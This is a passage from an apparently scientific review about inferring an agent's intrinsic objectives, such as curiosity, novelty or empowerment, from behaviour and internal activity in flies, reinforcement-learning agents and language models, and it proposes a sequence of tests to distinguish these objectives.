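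Comparing internal activity narrowed the list further. In the flies, internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as accurately as movement did. The ratio was the same for DIAYN and slightly below 1 for Never Give Up. The agent trained for learning progress behaved predictably, but its internal activity added nothing to the predictions. The researchers also found pairs of signals in DIAYN's network whose difference tracked turning and whose sum tracked forward speed, as the activity of the two halves of the brain region does in flies. The correlations were 0.15 for turning and 0.41 for speed, compared with 0.19 and 0.43 in flies and 0.02 and 0.11 in the untrained network.

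### Is DIAYN the fly's objective?

Some of DIAYN's success may come from the classifier pooling turns from different runs, because each DIAYN run had its own skill. A classifier that recognised the skill could guess the direction the skill favoured without detecting any preparation for a particular turn. Turns from different flies were also pooled. The published counts imply that always guessing each fly's more common direction would score 61.4%, compared with the classifier's 66.5% from brain activity. The classifier may not have identified individual flies, but testing it on flies and skills left out of its training would have shown whether it relied on recognising them.

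The signal can also come from outside the part of the agent that makes decisions. A classifier given only the DIAYN agent's raw sense of its own body predicted 79.1% of turns correctly, nearly as many as one given the network's activity.

Another possible cause of the variety among the flies is how they were mounted on the ball. The team that recorded them attributes part of their turning bias to small differences in mounting. If these differences explain much of the spread, an objective that rewards variety would be wrongly credited with explaining variation that the experimental setup produced. Keeping one skill per run isn't enough to explain DIAYN's own spread, since another method that did the same varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.03.

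Even if the match is real, it may be weak evidence of what a fly wants. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly has one fairly fixed way of exploring and that evolution favours variety across the population. DIAYN's reward would then describe what evolution produced, and an individual fly would follow its own habit without needing to compute a reward for being different from other flies.

The evidence against the objectives that failed is also somewhat limited, because the researchers trained each one only once and changed several of the published methods to fit the simulation. An agent that turned only to the right might have done better if trained again. The researchers trained only one agent on an ordinary reward, which it got for approaching a smell, and then tested it without any smell. It turned only to the right, which is weak evidence against the many other ordinary rewards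 a fly might have.

### When the true objective is not on the list

The maze study's ranking of candidate objectives merits some confidence, because checks showed that the task and the fitting procedure could tell them apart. The rat study assumes a formula and estimates the size of one term in it. The fly study shows that one objective can produce several fly-like patterns at once, but reports no recovery test. Such a test could replace the fly data with the behavior of an agent trained on a different reward, and check whether the comparison favored that reward or DIAYN.

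Recovery tests don't help if the true objective is not among the candidates. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* (2024) states that, with enough data, its own scoring method should give all the weight to the candidate that most closely resembles the true process. More data would then make an observer more confident in that candidate, even if it is wrong. If the rat is only repeating its choices, and the only candidates are reward and information, a longer record would increasingly support negative curiosity.

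Simulating the best-ranked model offers some protection against accepting a bad one. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (2024) treats simulation as a separate step from ranking the models, because a model that can't reproduce an important pattern has failed even if the others do worse. But a flexible model may reproduce every pattern in the data it was fitted to. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026) calls a good fit necessary but not sufficient, and recommends testing models in situations outside the data used to fit them.

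One such test would shrink the maze's random region from 50 states to 3. If someone still spent half their time there, each random state would take up a sixth of their time and be worth 2.6 bits of novelty, less than the 4 bits for an average state on the path or in the traps. A novelty seeker would therefore spend less time in the region, but a surprise seeker would still prefer it because moves within it would remain unpredictable. The agent that Modirshanechi and colleagues have already fitted predicts how much people's visits should fall, without any new settings. If people visited the smaller region as often as the original, novelty would be the wrong explanation, even though it beat the other three in the original maze.

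## Inferring the objective of a trained artificial agent

An experimenter can run an artificial agent thousands of times, change one detail of its world between runs, and record its internal activity. That should make its objective easier to identify than a rat's or a fly's. But many studies of language models still rely mainly on the model's choices in one task.

### Language models in Little Alchemy 2

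In the game Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements in pairs to make new ones. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs, or 1.3%, produce anything. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared five language models with records from 29,493 people. Each model made 500 attempts per run, and its prompt contained the rules, the elements it had and its past attempts.

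| Player | Average number of elements discovered in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

Pan and colleagues then used regression to predict each player's choice of elements from two scores, uncertainty and empowerment. An element's uncertainty score is √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts and t is how often the player has chosen that element. Its empowerment score is an estimate of how many new elements it will lead to. "Human", for example, leads to 83 and "alien" to one. A neural network supplied the initial estimates, which then rose after successes and fell after failures.

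Most of the models gave almost no weight to empowerment, much less than people did. o1 was the exception, giving more weight than people to both empowerment and uncertainty. Pan and colleagues conclude that most language models explore mainly to reduce uncertainty, while people and o1 balance this with empowerment.

The weights describe the choices well enough but are poor evidence of an intrinsic reward. The players' task was to discover new elements, and making "human" is a good way to do that. An agent that cared only about the task and planned ahead would therefore give empowerment a large weight. Even a short-sighted player would give it some weight, because the score for a pair includes the probability that the pair works. The score is closer to the value of a position in the game than to a channel capacity, so o1's large weight may show only that it plays well. A better test would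 reward the player for making one named element. Only an empowerment seeker would then still want elements that open up other branches of the game, because they would be useless for the task.

The uncertainty score is a count-based novelty bonus. At attempt 100, it is 2.15 for an element the player has never used and 0.68 for one used nine times, regardless of how much the player could learn from either. Trying rarely used elements also helps with the task, since repeating a known pair never produces anything new. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the weight on uncertainty but not the weight on empowerment. A model that chooses more randomly repeats itself less, so the weight on uncertainty could increase even if the model doesn't estimate uncertainty.

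### Looking inside Llama

To find out whether the models represented these scores internally, Pan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the larger Llama model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-describes another network's activity as a combination of features, ideally with only a few active at once. In each layer, they looked for the feature that best matched each score. The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73), and the best match for empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The feature that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. They concluded that the model decides before it has processed empowerment.

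The correlations don't establish that conclusion. Early layers carry a lot of information about which word the model is reading. If the model often uses water, the word "water" alone predicts both a low uncertainty score and a high chance that the model will choose water. The model's answer also comes from its last layer, so a good prediction from layer 1 doesn't mean the decision is final there.

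Removing a feature is a stronger test. Setting the empowerment feature to zero reduced the model's already small weight on empowerment, which suggests that the feature influences its choices. Setting the uncertainty feature to zero made most of the model's moves invalid, leaving too few to analyse. The model apparently needs that feature to follow the game, so the experiment can't show whether it also uses the feature to seek uncertainty. In the smaller Llama model, the same intervention lowered the weight on uncertainty, but the model also discovered far fewer elements.

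### What newer models do

These models are now old, and later studies complicate these findings. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) came closer to removing the task. On each of 144 trials, 175 people and five language models chose which of six potions to make and then guessed its recipe. The experimenters didn't tell people there would be a test afterwards or pay them for learning recipes.

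People chose the correct ingredients on 40% of trials while learning and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people while learning but worse in the test, because they kept making potions they had already solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. Every trial still ended with a message of success or failure, and a model trained to complete tasks may have treated success as the task, so GPT-5's repetition doesn't necessarily show a lack of curiosity. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and prompting it to reason step by step somewhat reduced its drop between learning and test.

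Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five newer language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose batches of chemistry and biology experiments. The researchers scored each choice by a statistical model's prediction of its value and by how uncertain that prediction was. The language models that reasoned before choosing picked experiments with less uncertain predictions than every statistical strategy that used predictions, even a purely greedy one. An observer who fitted a reward to these choices would probably report negative curiosity, as Konaka and Naoki did for their rat.

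Yet the models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. The strength of this stated intention did not correlate with how novel their chosen experiments were, and explicitly telling them to explore made no difference. Akke and colleagues then removed the list of past experiments from the prompt and let the models learn from those results only through a statistical tool. The experiments the models chose became about as uncertain as those chosen by Thompson sampling, and matched their stated intentions better. The researchers conclude that the models intend to explore but stay too close to the examples in the prompt. The tool may have caused some of the change, because it recommended candidates. Even so, an observer should check that an agent can find informative options before concluding that it dislikes them.

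Pan and colleagues counted how often a player had used an element, while Akke and colleagues measured how unsure a statistical model was about a whole experiment. Because these measures differ, the two studies do not show that language models went from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) report in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* that newer language models with well-designed supporting software have nearly mastered the public games in ARC-AGI-3, where players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they played, because someone who pushes an object repeatedly could be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a mistaken belief. They used the players' words and the models' written reasoning to classify the purpose of each stretch of play.

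People and language models acted sometimes to reach a goal, sometimes to gather information, and sometimes to do both. Both groups often tested a specific hypothesis, but people were more likely than the models to explore without one. Even the actions taken only to gather information may have been a means to winning, since nobody can win without learning the rules.

### Agents whose training has ended

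A curiosity bonus works by changing an agent's weights during training. Engineers then usually fix the weights and stop computing the bonus, so the agent no longer receives any reward for surprise or learning. It may still explore, for several possible reasons:

- It has habits. Training strengthened certain movements in response to certain sights.
- It has an acquired taste for the kinds of places that used to be surprising, whether or not they still are.
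- It tracks its uncertainty. Its memory contains what it has seen so far, and its weights turn that record into something like a belief.

An early experiment with Super Mario Bros. illustrates the difficulty. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Level 1 with curiosity as its only reward, then ran it unchanged on two other levels. It travelled an average distance of 319 on Level 3, which looks similar to Level 1, but only 32 on Level 2, which takes place at night. An agent that tracked what was unfamiliar should have found plenty to explore in the night level. Habits or preferences tied to the look of Level 1 explain the result better. How an agent processes images also affects whether its skills transfer. In later tests, Burda and colleagues found that skills learned with inverse-model features transferred from day to night, while skills learned with random features did not.

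Pathak and colleagues also continued the agent's training on Level 3, with curiosity still its only reward, and its average distance fell from 319 to 98. The agent kept reaching an obstacle it couldn't pass. Everything before the obstacle was familiar, so the reward almost disappeared and the agent's behaviour deteriorated. An observer comparing this agent with the frozen one would probably have picked the frozen one as the curious agent.

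A frozen agent's behaviour can also depend on when its training stopped. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm with prediction error as its reward and saved copies during training. After about 15,000 episodes, the arm preferred a red cube to a blue one and had begun to lift it. At around 70,000 it was balancing cubes on their edges, and after 80,000 it began moving both cubes at once. The reward formula stayed the same, but the predictions kept improving, so the actions that earned the most reward changed. Someone who tested only the copy from episode 15,000 might conclude that its objective was to lift red cubes. Engineers sometimes freeze a policy on purpose. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) describes an exploration policy that learns from counts of states and changes, then stays fixed while it guides learning in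 new environments.

A new environment can distinguish the three explanations. Suppose an agent trained in many four-room buildings where the coin room was always on the left. We then put the coin on the right, with a label that gives its bias. An agent that learned a habit of turning left still turns left. An agent that likes watching coins finds the coin and keeps watching it, despite the label. An agent that tracks its uncertainty about the bias reads the label and leaves.

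An agent that follows a fixed routine, such as tossing the coin three times and leaving, could look as if it is tracking its uncertainty. We can distinguish the two by removing the label and using a less reliable coin, whose probability of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4. An agent needs only one toss to be 90% sure of the original coin's bias. With the new coin, it needs six more heads than tails, or the reverse, which takes about 25 tosses on average. An agent that tracks its uncertainty will therefore toss the new coin many more times, while one following the routine will still stop after three. A tracking agent should also start again if its memory is cleared.

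Changing an agent's available actions is another way to expose its habits. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) reports that learned rewards still worked for agents with a different set of actions, whereas transferred policies failed. The rewards still applied because they specify what to achieve rather than how to achieve it.

Finding that an agent tracks uncertainty doesn't show that it ever had a curiosity bonus, because training on task reward alone can produce similar exploration.

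### Beliefs and rewards have to be inferred together

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour may not identify its goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, and who tries to describe the system as acting optimally towards a goal in the environment it believes it is in. The paper proves that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial, and explains that most have many. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem by treating the environment as known and inferring only the goal.

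The framework also shows how an agent's goal can mislead an observer about its beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks a prize has a 60% chance of being in box A and a 40% chance of being in box B. It gets two guesses, needs only one to be right, and receives no feedback between them. It should guess A and then B. The second guess matters only if the first was wrong, so the agent makes it as if it had learned that A was empty. Someone who saw only the second guess might wrongly infer that the agent considered B more likely.

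Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an agent's reward and its model of the world at the same time. Their method multiplies two quantities for each candidate pair:

(probability of the agent's choices, given the reward and model) × exp(λ × Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a))

P̂ is the probability that the agent's supposed model assigns to what happened after each action, and λ expresses how accurate the observer assumes the model is. Without the second factor, an observer can't distinguish an agent that gets a high reward from one with falsely optimistic expectations.

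Suppose an agent spends 20 steps in the coin room and receives no pay. It might enjoy watching coins, or it might wrongly believe that the room pays on half of all steps. Either could explain its choice of room equally well. With λ = 1, the second factor makes the false belief about a million times less plausible than a correct one, but with λ = 0.1, it makes it only four times less plausible. The inferred objective therefore depends heavily on the assumed value of λ, which the agent's choices can't justify by themselves. Wei and colleagues also consider only rewards that depend on the state and the action, so an observer looking for curiosity would have to add rewards on beliefs.

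Measuring beliefs separately removes some of this ambiguity. Akke and colleagues used another language model to read the beliefs expressed in each reasoning trace. If an agent updates correctly, its beliefs move on average only as much as its uncertainty falls. All the models' beliefs moved more than that, so the models were overreacting to new data.

An agent that overreacts to evidence can seem less interested in information than it is. For example, it might become 99% sure of the coin's bias after a single toss, when it should be 90% sure. It would then expect 0.025 bits from a second toss instead of 0.211. If it refuses to give up 0.1 units for that toss, an observer who assumes that its beliefs are correct will conclude that it values a bit at less than half a unit, when it could value a bit at almost 4 units.

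### A sequence of tests

The four rooms suggest a sequence of tests for a trained agent. This sequence is a proposal based on the results so far, not a published protocol, and its predictions are for idealised agents.

The experimenter should first check that the agent can remember enough tosses to learn the coin's bias and can recognise which options are informative. Each test uses a new building and a cleared memory, and changes one thing. We assume that every agent also cares slightly about pay and that each toss or button press has a tiny cost, so no agent tosses the coin or presses a button without a reason.

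1. Make the information useless. Put equal prizes in both boxes, make sure the agent knows this, and see whether it still tosses the coin. Surprise, novelty, information and a taste for coins all predict that it will, so this test can't separate them. It also can't separate empowerment from task reward.
2. Let learning finish. Keep the agent in the coin room until it is practically certain of the bias, then see whether it goes on tossing. A surprise seeker and an agent with a taste for coins both continue. The other four stop.
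3. Add noise that the agent can trigger. Provide a button, unlike anything in training, that shows one of eight random symbols, and let the agent press it until the symbols are familiar and it knows they are random. Only a surprise seeker keeps pressing. An empowerment seeker may value having the button, because it can choose between a symbol and a blank screen, but it doesn't need to press it.
4. Remove control but keep variety. Offer two identical-looking lever rooms, one with working levers and one where the lamps light at random, and let the agent learn which is which. Empowerment predicts a preference for the working levers, and surprise a preference for the random lamps. The other four candidates predict no preference.
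5. Offer a trade against reward. Measure how much pay the agent gives up for its favourite activity, and how that amount changes when the activity changes.

| Candidate | Tosses a useless coin | Keeps tossing when certain | Keeps pressing for noise | Preferred lever room | Pay it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Random lamps | Rises with the number of random symbols |
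| Novelty | Yes | No | No | Neither | Falls with each visit, even if there was nothing to learn |
| Information gain | Yes | No | No | Neither | Falls as the agent becomes certain |
| Empowerment | No | No | No | Working levers | Rises with the number of lamps it controls |
| Task reward | No | No | No | Neither | None |
| Taste for coins | Yes | Yes | No | Neither | The same whatever the coin could teach it |

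The first four tests distinguish all the candidate objectives except novelty and information gain, which predict the same results on all four. The trade separates these two if the agent has to give something up to enter an unvisited room whose contents it already knows, because only a novelty seeker would do so.

The trade also tests whether the agent responds to the right quantity. Suppose each agent values one bit at 1 unit. A surprise seeker will give up to 3 units per step to watch a screen with eight random symbols, and up to 6 units for one with 64. An empowerment seeker will give up to 2 units for four levers and up to 1 unit for two. An information seeker will give up to 0.531 units for its first toss of the coin and, on average, less for each later toss. An agent that merely likes screens, levers or coins has no reason to match these amounts.

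Even perfect tests could not distinguish some pairs of objectives. An agent rewarded for certainty can make the same choices as one rewarded for a correct private guess. An ordinary agent that expects to learn later which lamp gives a reward will prefer working levers, as an empowerment seeker does, unless the experimenter can convince it that no lamp will ever give one.

The hardest case is an agent trained only on task reward, in worlds where information nearly always helped. It may toss useless coins until it is certain and then stop, as an information seeker would. If it learns from past tosses that they never help, it may stop tossing useless coins altogether. If it keeps giving up task reward to toss new ones, it now behaves like an information seeker, although its training reward did not include information. The observer then has to decide whether to infer the reward that trained the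 agent or the objective that best describes it now.

### What access to internals adds

The training code shows which bonus the agent received, and saved copies show how its behaviour changed, but neither shows what the final agent computes when it chooses. To find out, the experimenter could look for an internal signal that tracks the agent's certainty about the coin, then change it from "unsure" to "sure" while leaving the room and the agent's memory as they were. An agent that tosses the coin because it is uncertain should stop, while one that values coins for their own sake should continue.

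The Llama experiments show why such a change has to be precise. If removing a signal stops the agent from making valid moves, we can't tell from the result what the signal was for. A useful control would be to ask the agent which way the coin is biased and check that it can still play the game. If it reports more certainty, still plays normally and no longer pays for tosses, that would be good evidence that its certainty affects its choices.

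Written reasoning is easier to inspect, but it needs the same kind of check. In the study by Akke and colleagues, the beliefs expressed in the reasoning traces agreed well with the models' choices (a correlation of 0.76), but the stated intentions to explore were a poor guide to how much the models explored.
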